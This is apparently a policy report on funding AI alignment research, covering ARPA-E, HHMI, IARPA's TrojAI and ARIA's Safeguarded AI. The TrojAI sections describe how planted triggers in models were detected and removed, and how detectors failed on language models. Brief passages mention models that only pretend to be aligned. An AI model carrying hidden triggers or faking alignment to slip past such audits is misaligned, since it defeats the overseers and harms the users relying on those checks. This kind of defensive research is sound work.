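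The data have since allowed others to try again. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public contest in automated prediction and scored it with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if not

Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, when they could train on the first round's outcomes. Of the claims their models ranked in the top fifth, 78 percent replicated, compared with 33 percent of those in the bottom fifth. The third round drew its claims from a different project, on health behavior, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. That round had just 41 usable claims, so bad luck may partly explain the result. The Center for Open Science thinks models would need to score below 0.20 consistently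 to be useful in practice.

### TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI program, which ran from 2020 until about the end of 2024, is the closest of the four to technical alignment research. It aimed to detect whether somebody had planted a trigger in a finished model, even when the inspector knew little about the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the program's final account. The people who ran and performed the research wrote it, but they are frank about what did not work.

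For each model, a team's detector gave a probability that the model contained a trigger. IARPA at first scored these answers by cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = average of −ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

A detector that always outputs a probability of 50 percent scores about 0.69. The early target was half that, 0.345, which a detector would reach by assigning the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent every time. IARPA later switched to AUC.

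NIST, which had also scored the speech tests of the 1980s, built the models and ran the competition with several partner laboratories. In a typical round it published one set of models for practice and kept two more secret, a test set and a holdout set. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on machines with no internet connection, so nobody could examine the secret models by hand. A team could enter about every 12 hours and see its result on a public leaderboard. NIST used the holdout set to check whether teams were learning the peculiarities of the test set through repeated entries. The program produced 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers.

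In each of 11 early rounds, the best entry beat the 0.345 target. NIST tried to make each round harder than the last, so a steady score probably meant progress. But detectors often worked only on the kind of model they had been tuned for. When the evaluators tested entries from three image-recognition rounds on models from the other two, one team's good entries from December 2020 did poorly on models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's entries did better on other rounds' models each time. Every team had to do a lot of extra work to move from images to text.

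Hidden triggers were much harder to detect in large language models. In April 2024, four teams ranked 12 secret language models perfectly, for an AUC of 1, but in these models a fixed phrase set off a fixed reply almost every time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst result was close to guessing. Weaker triggers had made little difference on smaller question-answering models. In October 2024, no entry in a new language-model round got an AUC above 0.6. Cross-entropy was above 1, worse than answering 50 percent every time, which means the detectors often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

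The measure also counted some useful discoveries as errors. Clean models sometimes learn a false shortcut during training, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. If a detector flagged such a model, the result was scored as a false alarm. Reese and colleagues say some of their methods can help find and fix these accidental flaws. Most alignment researchers are looking for something closer to these flaws than to planted triggers.

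Late in the program, IARPA added rounds on removing triggers. It scored teams on reducing how often the triggers worked and on preserving the models' general ability. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the top entry for language models still left the triggers working about 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 41 percent, but its models then scored 25 percent on a test with four options per question, the same as guessing.

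### What the test teams could and could not prevent

TrojAI gives the clearest evidence that an independent test team is worth paying for. In the February 2021 round, one team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the practice models but badly on both secret sets, the test set and the holdout set. Its next entry did worse on the practice models and much better on the secret sets. If the team had graded itself on the practice models, it might have stopped three entries too early. The teams the evaluators examined did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had apparently not learned the test answers by entering repeatedly.

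Teams fitted their answers to the scoring formula even though the models were secret. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes severely. The penalty for calling a clean model 99.9 percent likely to have a trigger is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for calling it 90 percent likely, though a buyer would reject the model either way. So teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. One team had its detector output only 0 or 0.92 and got the best cross-entropy of its round, 0.147. Another entry was better at distinguishing clean models from those with triggers, with an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244. The evaluators noticed this because they kept every answer and could score it by several rules. The discovery helped persuade IARPA to change the measure, and an alignment program should probably keep its raw results for the same reason.

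In SCORE, different people made the forecasts and coordinated the replications, and this separation exposed the failure of the automated systems. Compared only with expert opinion, those systems would have looked modestly successful. The evaluation team for In the Moment was less separate. Its listed primary researchers include people from Kitware, which built algorithms, and from BBN, which worked on the human attributes. More independence would guard against a biased choice of scenarios or participants, but it could not establish a correct answer for the thief's case. Similarly, an outside examiner could have repeated the StarCraft study with a different game, but would still have had to decide what counts as a good explanation.

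Tests also became harder to build as models grew. In TrojAI's first image round, in June 2020, NIST had 100 models in the test set and 100 in the holdout set. The April 2024 language-model round had 12 models in the test set, and neither that round nor the October one had a holdout set. There were too few April models for the evaluators to analyze which features made them hard to judge. No language model in the program had more than 9 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model.

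The tests have outlasted most of what the performers built to pass them. A detector tuned to one TrojAI round was often of little use in the next, but the program's models are public, and Reese and colleagues say that researchers elsewhere now use them as a standard benchmark. SCORE's data, code and materials are also open to anyone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used 89 SCORE replications to train automated traders and another 30, unpublished at the time, to test markets in which people and machines traded together.

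An alignment program could plan for this by making sealed test models one of its main products and funding them from the start, but models large enough to matter would be hard to get. TrojAI could start work on language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, which supports IFP's complaint that the program was too removed from the frontier companies. Testing detectors on the models people use would require one of those companies to plant faults in its own best model or let someone else do it.

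## Manager control compared with grants and researcher freedom

Somebody has to choose the teams before a sealed test can show how well their methods work, and then decide, as the work goes on, which teams should get more money and which should stop. The ARPA model gives both decisions to a program manager. Most funders let peer reviewers choose the teams and then leave the researchers alone, and a few pick talented people and let them study whatever they like. The evidence on which arrangement produces better research comes mainly from ARPA-E and American biomedical science, and none of it comes from alignment.

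### When managers overrule reviewers

ARPA-E is unusually easy to study because it collects reviewers' scores but lets its directors ignore them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, each scored from 1 to 5 and most reviewed two to four times. As in their earlier work for the National Academies, they calculated where the funding cutoff in each program would have fallen if proposals had been chosen by average score. In a program on batteries for electric cars, for example, 74 teams applied and the director funded nine, so the cutoff was the ninth-highest score.

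Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent had scored below the line. If directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been close to 69 percent, so they did pay some attention to the scores. The National Academies assessment found that the share of projects chosen at a director's discretion varied widely, from about 30 percent in some programs to 91 percent in another.

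Directors seem to have looked for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. Goldstein and Kearney found that a proposal's highest score helped predict whether it was funded, but that the lowest score made almost no difference once the highest was taken into account. They also searched the reviewers' comments for 15 words that might reveal an attitude to risk. Only "creative" helped predict funding beyond the scores, and it appeared in 2 percent of reviews.

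Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference between projects from below the line and the others in whether they led to a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. In one of their 15 main comparisons, projects with an especially harsh reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but with that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

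"No consistent difference" is a weaker finding than it sounds. On patent applications, the estimate slightly favored the low-scoring projects, by 2.6 points, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points worse to 25 points better. And nobody knows what would have come of the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down. The study therefore shows that directors' unorthodox picks did about as well as their orthodox ones, as far as anyone could tell within a few years. It doesn't show that a portfolio chosen by reviewers would have done worse. (Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, which he discloses.)

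The ARPA-E evidence shows even less about breakthroughs. If one project in a thousand changes an industry, and a good manager can double that rate, the chance of at least one such success among 165 projects is about 15 percent without the manager and 28 percent with one. In either case there would most likely be none, and evaluators would have to count papers and patents instead of the breakthroughs ARPA-E was set up to find.

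Research outside ARPA-E gives some support to both manager discretion and reviewers' scores. The National Academies committee cites an experiment in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which is the usual argument for letting a manager overrule them. It also cites a study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Among grants that NIH funded, a clearly worse review score was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents, so the scores had some predictive value. The committee's evidence least favorable to managers comes from hiring, where people whom managers hired despite low scores on a job test tended to leave sooner than people who had scored well.

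### ARPA-E against its neighbors

Comparing ARPA-E with other funders avoids some of these problems. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) covers nearly 4,000 awards that the department made between 2010 and 2015, mostly to companies and universities. ARPA-E's awards were more likely than similar awards from the department's other offices to produce both a publication and a patent. In the working-paper version, Goldstein and Narayanamurti estimated that the odds were at least five times higher. If 2 percent of ordinary awards produced both, five times the odds would mean that about 9 percent of ARPA-E's awards did.

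That is a big difference, but it is hard to say what caused it, because the comparison tests the whole ARPA model at once and can't separate the effects of its elements. The choice of topic may explain much of it. The department divides its other offices into basic science, which naturally leads to papers, and applied work, which leads to improvements in existing technology. ARPA-E funds work in between, where one project can easily yield both a paper and a patent. An ordinary grant panel told to fund the same topics might have done nearly as well.

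A company can also hold patents without having a working product. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger et al., 2020) followed startups that ARPA-E had funded. According to UMass Amherst, those with ARPA-E money in 2010 patented at twice the rate of similar firms. They also did better in business than rejected applicants, but the researchers detected no advantage over other clean-energy startups. The sample had only 25 ARPA-E startups, so the researchers could have missed a modest advantage. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an agency spokesperson objects that they left out startups that grew from university projects.

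Goldstein, who worked on all of these studies, told the University of Cambridge that ARPA agencies are "mission-focused", and she sees no evidence that the model would work well as a general fund for science and technology. Some parts of alignment, such as finding planted flaws in a model, have a clear mission in her sense, but the more philosophical parts look closer to general science.

### Freedom at Howard Hughes

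The best evidence for leaving researchers alone comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit that funds "people, not projects". It appoints biomedical scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failures and lets them change direction freely. An ordinary NIH grant instead pays for a project whose aims the scientist set in advance.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records. The HHMI scientists published about 40 percent more papers, and roughly twice as many that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published about a third more papers that drew fewer citations than any of their earlier work.

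Howard Hughes scientists had both more hits and more flops, which suggests that they took bigger risks after their appointment. If the institute had only been good at spotting rising stars, its scientists should have had more hits and fewer flops. Some of the effect may still come from selection, because two scientists with equal records on paper can look very different to a panel that interviews them. The appointment also brings longer and more flexible funding as well as freedom, so the study can't isolate the effect of freedom. Citation counts are also an awkward measure for alignment, where a paper on an easy problem may attract more citations than one on a hard problem because more people can build on it.

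The study implies less about an ARPA program than people sometimes assume, because its comparison group had fixed aims and nobody actively managing them. A program manager can rewrite the aims, as ARPA-E did when the iron battery team at Case Western discovered that its conductivity target was unnecessary. The study is evidence against holding scientists to a plan they wrote before they knew much, which a good manager would also avoid.

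Manso's theoretical work is more of a challenge. He argues that strict rules for ending projects suit the improvement of known technologies, while exploring new ones requires patience with early failure. Pierre Azoulay, who co-wrote the Howard Hughes study, later answered this with colleagues in *Funding Breakthrough Research*. They say that an ARPA agency moves the exploring from the researcher to the manager, who tries several approaches at once and expects some to fail. A team may lose its funding, but the program continues with other approaches. This answer makes sense, but the paper offers no data for it, and it holds only if the manager can recognize which approach is failing.

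### What a review is worth

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal records to study how program directors managed ongoing projects. Directors changed projects often, especially their schedules, and reacted more to bad performance than to good. Projects whose time or budget was cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut.

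Goldstein and Kearney think the directors spotted weak projects and limited the losses. That may be right, but ending a project early can also damage sound work, since a team that planned for three years and gets two may have nothing finished. Testing which explanation is correct would require letting some of the projects chosen for termination run to the end, which ARPA-E didn't do. All but three of the projects it ended early had a red rating in their last quarter, but this is weak evidence that they were failing, because the director who gives the rating also recommends the termination.

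Funders rarely end projects early for technical reasons. ARPA-E ended about 6 percent of its projects early. The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program (ATP), an older scheme partly inspired by DARPA, ended 10 percent of its 768 awards early between 1990 and 2004. ATP attributes only about 11 of those terminations, or 14 percent, to a lack of technical progress. More than half had business causes, such as a new owner or a change of strategy.

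How much a go/no-go review helps depends on how accurately the manager judges projects. Suppose a manager funds ten projects, two of which would succeed if funded to the end. Each costs $1 million before a halfway review and $1 million after it. If the manager judges good and bad projects correctly 80 percent of the time, on average 1.6 of the two good projects (2 × 0.8) and 1.6 of the eight bad ones (8 × 0.2) pass. A manager who flips a coin passes, on average, one good project and four bad ones.

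| Halfway review | Good projects that continue | Bad projects that continue | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Right 80% of the time | 1.6 | 1.6 | $13.2 million | $8.25 million |
| Coin flip | 1 | 4 | $15 million | $15 million |
| Right about 80% of bad projects but only 30% of good ones | 0.6 | 1.6 | $12.2 million | about $20 million |

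The review that is right 80 percent of the time raises the share of good projects from one in five to one in two. The coin flip saves $5 million but leaves the share at one in five. Each success then costs more than it would with no review, because the manager has already spent $1 million on every project the coin eliminates. With these figures, a review has to be right about 69 percent of the time before it lowers the cost of a success.

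The last row is the most worrying for alignment. It describes a review that is good at rejecting bad work but usually rejects good work too, because good work on a hard problem has little to show at the halfway point. Wentworth's Alice would fail it. Such a review costs the most per success of any option in the table, though a budget office might like it because it cuts spending the most.

If the review came after a tenth of the money had been spent, instead of half, it would need to be right only about 53 percent of the time to pay for itself. That favors quick, cheap trials like the two-week pilots in AICRAFT, provided that two weeks of work gives some evidence about whether the idea is good.

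The value of a go/no-go review depends on how informative the milestone is, and alignment milestones vary widely. An auditing tool's win rate on sealed models is probably informative enough to justify stopping a team that makes no progress. Nobody has a milestone that informative for research on the ways that far more capable systems might fail. A manager could reasonably put strict reviews on the first kind of project and none on the second. ARPA-E's directors may also judge projects better than the milestones alone would allow, since they talk to the teams every quarter, but nobody has measured how often the directors are right.

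### How alignment researchers get money now

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with £15 million, is the closest thing to a government program of alignment grants. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ARIA, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Amazon also supplies computing power. The first round closed that September, and AISI said in *Our priority research areas* that it expected to reopen applications in summer 2026.

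The institute publishes a long list of research questions, sorted by academic discipline, but applicants can propose others. The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the field underrates. It also admits that some areas get more detail mostly because its own staff and collaborators have worked on them, which is why so many of the alignment questions concern debate and related methods. The list has some of the influence of a program thesis, but nobody has to defend it to skeptical colleagues, as ARPA-E's directors must do with their theses.

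The selection process also borrows from ARPA. Each shortlisted team works for four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helps improve the proposal. A separate panel then judges it, and individual funders may also score it by their own criteria. In an ARPA program, the person who shapes a project usually picks it as well. The British arrangement guards against a sponsor's attachment to an idea, but it also takes the decision away from the person who understands the proposal best.

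According to the UK AI Security Institute's guidance, teams receive their money monthly in arrears, after they submit reports based on milestones. The sponsor may check in along the way. This gives the funders some control, but the guidance does not describe scheduled go/no-go reviews or assign anyone to redirect a team. Each funding agreement sets the remaining terms. A team could presumably miss a milestone, explain why and carry on, as usually happened at ARPA-E.

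Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has been one of the field's largest private funders. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it expected to spend about $40 million within five months, on grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began by submitting 300 words. The call listed 21 research areas, and Open Philanthropy said the list leaned toward areas its grant evaluators already knew.

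It marked eight areas as favorites, including hidden triggers and models that only pretend to be aligned. It warned applicants of a higher bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning AI that far surpasses people. Reviewers would have the most trouble telling good proposals from bad in these areas. The drift toward easier problems that Wentworth describes can therefore start with the choice of areas, before any manager has set a milestone. But the favorites also included a very hard problem, estimating the probability of misbehavior too rare to find by testing.

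Both funders pay for research that others propose, so they can't easily commission a missing piece, such as a large set of sealed test models. A focused research organization might be better at producing one because it has its own full-time staff. Kraprayoon suggests this kind of temporary institute for well-defined goals, and Open Philanthropy's call invited applications from such groups. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* credits early organizations of this kind with the largest map yet of which drugs act on which targets in the body, and with a 27-fold cut in the cost of studying proteins. FAS also welcomes X-Labs, an NSF scheme that offers up to $1.5 billion for team science, with payments tied to milestones. FAS is a supporter of team science, and a list of successes can't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. But these achievements are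 of the right type, because they are large, dull and useful to everyone, and university labs would have had little reason to take them on.

| Way of funding | Who sets the question | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA program | The manager, with the agency head's approval | The agency, usually on the manager's advice |
| Alignment Project | Researchers, guided by the institute's list | The funders, who pay after milestone reports |
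| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Researchers, mostly within 21 areas the funder chose | Nobody named in the call, though the funder can decline to renew |
| Focused research organization | Its founders, who need a funder to agree | Its leaders, or the funder if payments depend on milestones |
| Howard Hughes appointment | The scientist | The scientist, or the institute when the appointment comes up for renewal |

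An agency could combine these options, using an institute to build the sealed models, an ARPA program to develop tools that do well on them, and ordinary grants or long appointments to support the people who study whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Azoulay and colleagues also see the ARPA model as one part of a varied system and warn against substituting it for the rest.

### One person's judgment

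Giving a manager this much control is riskier in a field whose experts disagree. The more freedom managers have, the more the results depend on how good they are, a general problem that Azoulay and colleagues call "the dark side of discretion." They also point out that accountability is weak, because a manager leaves after a few years, usually before anybody can tell what the program achieved. If the program fails, that may not affect the manager's next job.

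A battery program director who backed the wrong chemistry would at least see it miss the cost target. A manager who believed that interpretability was the key to alignment could fund ten interpretability teams, see them all publish impressive papers, and leave office without learning whether the belief was right. An equally qualified manager might have decided not to fund interpretability at all.

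Peer review would not necessarily be safer, because a panel drawn from the same divided field would tend to reject disputed ideas. Reviewers also see less of the competition than a manager does. The typical ARPA-E reviewer in Goldstein and Kearney's data wrote only six reviews, while the program director saw all the proposals and could choose projects that covered different approaches. The battery program for electric cars, for example, funded new materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. A manager in alignment could fund a similar variety of approaches, if they were willing to pay for some they thought were wrong.

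Supporters of the ARPA model have a better reply, which is that several managers could run rival programs. Suppose experts favor three approaches, only one can work, and nobody knows which. A single manager who commits to one has a two-in-three chance of wasting the whole budget. Three managers with a third of the money each will waste two-thirds of it, but one of them will be funding the approach that can work. On average, the useful spending is the same. The gain comes later, if the agency can see which program is ahead and move money to it. That requires a common test that all three managers accept. Otherwise each will probably report success by their own standard.

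Three rival programs the size of GRIDS would cost $83 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its whole 2025 call. DARPA could easily afford that, but a small alignment agency might have to choose between one program of adequate size and three too small to achieve much. The managers would also have to hold different views. The National Academies committee found that ARPA-E recruits its directors mainly by word of mouth. In a field as small as alignment, recruiting this way could produce three managers who had all worked in the same two laboratories.

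*Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that program directors need colleagues they trust to challenge their ideas, and that the agency's head should make sure they aren't competing for program funding. An agency that planned to move money from the losing program to the winning one would create that competition. It could reduce the competition by promising each program director a fixed budget for the first phase, but it would then take longer to act on what it learned.

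Changes of manager are less of a worry, at least on ARPA-E's record. Most of its projects changed director, and the National Academies committee found no sign that this harmed them. Those projects were even somewhat more likely to lead to a patent application. But a new director of a battery program inherits an explicit cost target. If an alignment program depends on one person's sense of which research matters, a successor may not share it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI has already changed director.

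An agency could also test how well its managers choose projects, which ARPA-E never quite did. The main lesson for new agencies in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)* (Buck, 2022) is to "create variation", so that in five or ten years they can tell what worked. An alignment agency might, for instance, set aside a tenth of its money for proposals that reviewers liked and the manager rejected, choose among them by lottery, and have all the finished work judged by people who don't know how each project was funded. With only a few dozen projects, the results would be rough, but the agency could compare projects its managers chose with ones they rejected, which Goldstein and Kearney could not do.

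## Whether a fixed-term program can keep up with AI

The three positions also disagree about time. Buck's comparison would take five or ten years to produce an answer, an ordinary ARPA program lasts several years, and AI models change a great deal within months. A program that sticks to its plan may finish work that nobody needs anymore, while a manager who keeps changing the plan may lose sight of the original aim. ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the best case to study because ARIA has published its plans and its reasons for abandoning some of them.

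### ARIA and its directors

ARIA appoints its program managers, called Programme Directors, for three years and can extend the term by two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). They set technical goals, fund research teams and redirect the work, much as DARPA's managers do. ARIA expects the deadline to make them bold and force them to cut projects that aren't working. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS, DARPA's program on provably secure vehicle software, and says she saw this effect there.

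ARIA also plans for directors to leave before their programs end. It hopes that a newcomer will bring different ideas, whereas most organizations would want a new leader to keep things stable. Safeguarded AI has now been through such a change, along with several others.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | David Dalrymple publishes the first thesis |
| Mid-2024 | Work begins, with £59 million behind it |
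| 2025 | ARIA pays up to five teams for 3.5 months to plan a machine-learning institution |
| June 25, 2025 | ARIA invites full proposals for the institution, with £18 million for one winner |
| October 1, 2025 | Stated deadline for those proposals |
| November 28, 2025 | ARIA explains why it canceled the call |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops a planned second call for physical applications, such as power grids |
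| April 2026 | ARIA reports that Nora Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple |
| May 2026 | Ammann publishes a second thesis, and ARIA opens a £20 million call on cybersecurity |
| End of 2027 | Planned end |

### The machine-learning institution

Dalrymple's first thesis reserved the machine-learning work for a single institution. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* listed four jobs for that institution. Three were to train AI to turn human knowledge into formal models, to reason correctly from those models, and to check whether a plan was safe. The fourth was to train controllers whose safety could be guaranteed over a limited period.

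The £18 million was almost a third of the programme's budget, and it would have funded something more like a new AI laboratory than a research project. The winner had to be a nonprofit based in Britain, with strong security and a board whose only mission was to keep its decisions in the public interest. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but an AI company could set up an affiliated nonprofit with a separate board. ARIA expected the laboratory to keep most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets.

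In Dalrymple's call for proposals, applicants had to suggest a numerical measure for each of the four jobs and record how well existing tools did on it. They then had to forecast how the numbers would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. The forecast was a good thing to ask for, because a team's contribution depends on how much public models would improve without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a team would raise some success rate from 20 to 80 percent. For the same £18 million, it adds 50 points if public models would have reached 30 percent without its help, but only 5 if they would have reached 75 percent. A battery program has the same problem in principle, but the price of commercial batteries seldom changes fast enough to cancel out a program's contribution before its work begins.

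### Why ARIA canceled the call

Dalrymple described what happened in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable at release than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities he wanted the institution to develop would soon "come online" without it. He told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no team. The technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple had not realized that he could, but he quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive at the time approved the decision on a call.

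Dalrymple says the decision came very close to the application deadline, which the call had set for October 1. Unless ARIA had moved the deadline, it probably made the decision around the end of September and explained it publicly about two months later, in the interview published on November 28.

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for some of the four jobs. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary language models wrote programs, with proofs, from 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the easiest of three programming languages and 27 percent in the hardest. AI companies have good commercial reasons to improve at this, since the same skills help with everyday coding and mathematics. They have less reason to work on controllers with guaranteed behavior, which mostly interest people who run things like power grids. Dalrymple said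 only that "many" of the abilities would arrive by default. The second thesis still includes theory for certifying such controllers, but no institution now has the job of training them.

### A new director and a second thesis

The change of director is weak evidence about what happens when someone new to a program takes it over. Dalrymple had led the program for almost three years, including the time he spent designing it, and he stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA says that his successor, Ammann, had in effect been running it alongside him.

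The applications work changed more. Under the original timetable, ARIA would have chosen two to four fields in July 2026 and had products or real pilot projects running in them by the end of 2027. It dropped the second round of funding but let the existing projects finish, and it considered extending a few of the best. One of the existing teams, from the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and was building mathematical models of those chains.

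ARIA made the change because AI had advanced too fast. Dalrymple had wanted to show governments and companies a safer way to use powerful AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. His plan assumed that the most dangerous systems might never become openly available, and ARIA now considered that false.

Ammann's thesis starts from a different problem, that AI agents can write software far faster than anyone can check it. Ammann wants AI to close that gap by producing proofs as well as programs.

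| | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can do valuable work inside a gatekeeper, and build agreement that it should be used only that way | Let many AI agents model and verify critical systems, so that society is harder to attack |
| International agreement | Central to the plan | Less likely to come in time, so no longer the focus |
| Machine learning | One institution with £18 million | None; the £18 million goes to tools for modeling and proof |
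| Main evidence of success | An AI controller with proven limits on risk that outperforms existing operations, and an organization that uses such a system | Convincing demonstrations on important systems, and an open toolkit that others build on |
| First application | Physical systems such as power grids | Cybersecurity |

The new measures of success for the end of the programme are vaguer than the old ones. Tests can show whether a grid controller outperforms the existing system, but people can argue about whether a demonstration is convincing. Ammann says other people will probably build the most important applications after 2027. That may be true, but nobody will be able to check it in time to judge whether the programme worked.

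For the work along the way, the measures are much stricter. The cybersecurity call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to between three and six blue teams, which will build software and prove that it has certain security properties. A separate red team will try to break in. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
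2. For one week, the red team attacks the component. It has been able to watch the whole process, including the proofs.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

This is the HACMS approach on a much faster schedule. In HACMS, DARPA's hackers returned only at the end of each 18-month phase. A project running from September 1, 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for eight cycles. Outsiders can understand the result of each cycle, which is whether the red team got in. We learn little from a failed attack about flaws the attackers didn't think of, but the proof also rules out some of those.

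ARIA planned to notify the first winners by the end of July. In early December 2026, it was still promising on its programme page to announce them "in the coming months", so there are no published results to judge. Meanwhile, ARIA is accepting more blue-team proposals, which it reviews every quarter. It has also moved the programme from a group of work called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

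### Good steering or drift?

Supporters of the ARPA model can reasonably see this as a success. A program manager noticed that the world had changed, and ARIA let him cancel the largest award in his program after a couple of conversations. A grant panel would probably have chosen a winner, which would then have spent two years competing with much richer companies. The money stayed in the program and went to tools that become more useful as AI improves. ARPA-E seldom ended projects early, so ARIA's willingness to stop something this big is unusual. ARIA also acted before the money had gone out, which was cheaper than cancelling later.

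The less flattering interpretation is that the programme moved away from the problem it had set out to solve and toward work it could demonstrate. Dalrymple gave two reasons for the new choice of applications. One was that AI might transform society sooner than he had thought, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. The other, which counts against this interpretation, was that people will need good tools for overseeing AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own. But the appeal to fast feedback sounds much like Wentworth's streetlight. ARIA also already knew that the approach could work, because its incoming chief executive had shown this at DARPA a decade earlier. Verifying software with AI is still ambitious, but it is more likely to succeed than a new way to deploy every powerful AI system.

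The best evidence for this view is that the programme now hopes other people will solve alignment. The first of the open questions at the end of Ammann's second thesis is how much help the programme can get from AI agents, which depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Ammann plans to keep watching whether alignment methods continue to work, and whether it is fair to assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

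But the original design never tried to change an AI's goals either. It was relevant to the larger problem because governments and companies would, it was hoped, agree to use powerful AI only inside gatekeepers. Once Ammann stopped expecting them to agree in time, the design lost most of that relevance. Verified software can still limit what a misaligned system could break into, but it doesn't protect against a system that people have deliberately given access.

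So the program drifted, though probably for good reasons. ARPA-E kept the same goal when it relaxed a target for the iron battery, but ARIA changed both the goal and the targets, which leaves no fixed standard for judging whether the second program is better than the first. Ammann's plan to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier" makes that judgment even harder. Recalibrating is a sensible way to manage research in a fast-moving field, but managers who set targets as they go can nearly always report that they met them.

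### What it cost the applicants

ARIA's quick decision inconvenienced the people who had been writing proposals. An application was supposed to be 30 to 50 pages long and answer five technical questions and nine about the organization, including its legal structure and how the board would replace its members. Applicants also needed evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA chose them and, ideally, letters from researchers who had agreed to join.

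ARIA had paid up to five teams to prepare for three and a half months each. Other teams could apply without that support and would have prepared at their own expense. Some of this preparation was probably useful elsewhere, since a team with a plan, a board and conditional funding commitments could approach another funder. But those outside commitments depended on ARIA's award, so they presumably fell through.

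Once Dalrymple expected to choose nobody, stopping was kinder than putting the teams through reviews and interviews for an award that probably none of them would win. ARIA could have spared them more work by checking its assumptions in June, before it opened the call. Dalrymple was responding to a trend across four or five models, and some of those must have been released by then.

Good researchers have other options, especially in AI, so they may also hesitate to spend months on a proposal when the agency can suddenly cancel the competition. ARIA seems to have learned from this. In its later call, it limited the blue teams' proposals to five pages and planned to give its first decisions within a month of the deadline.

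The cancellation also disrupted the plan for maintaining the tools. Two groups of toolmakers were to finish in August or September 2027 and hand their code to the machine-learning institution, which would have maintained it. Ammann now lists long-term maintenance among the unsolved questions.

### How fast the work itself is changing

Dalrymple based his decision on how capable new models were. More recent figures show how quickly AI is changing research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March.

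If a manager in March had set a milestone of doubling that success rate within two years, it would have looked ambitious, but a company with no connection to the program would have met it in seven months. If ARIA's machine-learning institution had started at the beginning of 2026, it would have been less than halfway through its contract by then.

The average hides big differences between tasks, though. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. A manager therefore can't apply one rate of progress to a whole program. Some projects may be pointless within a year while others are still as hard as they were at the start.

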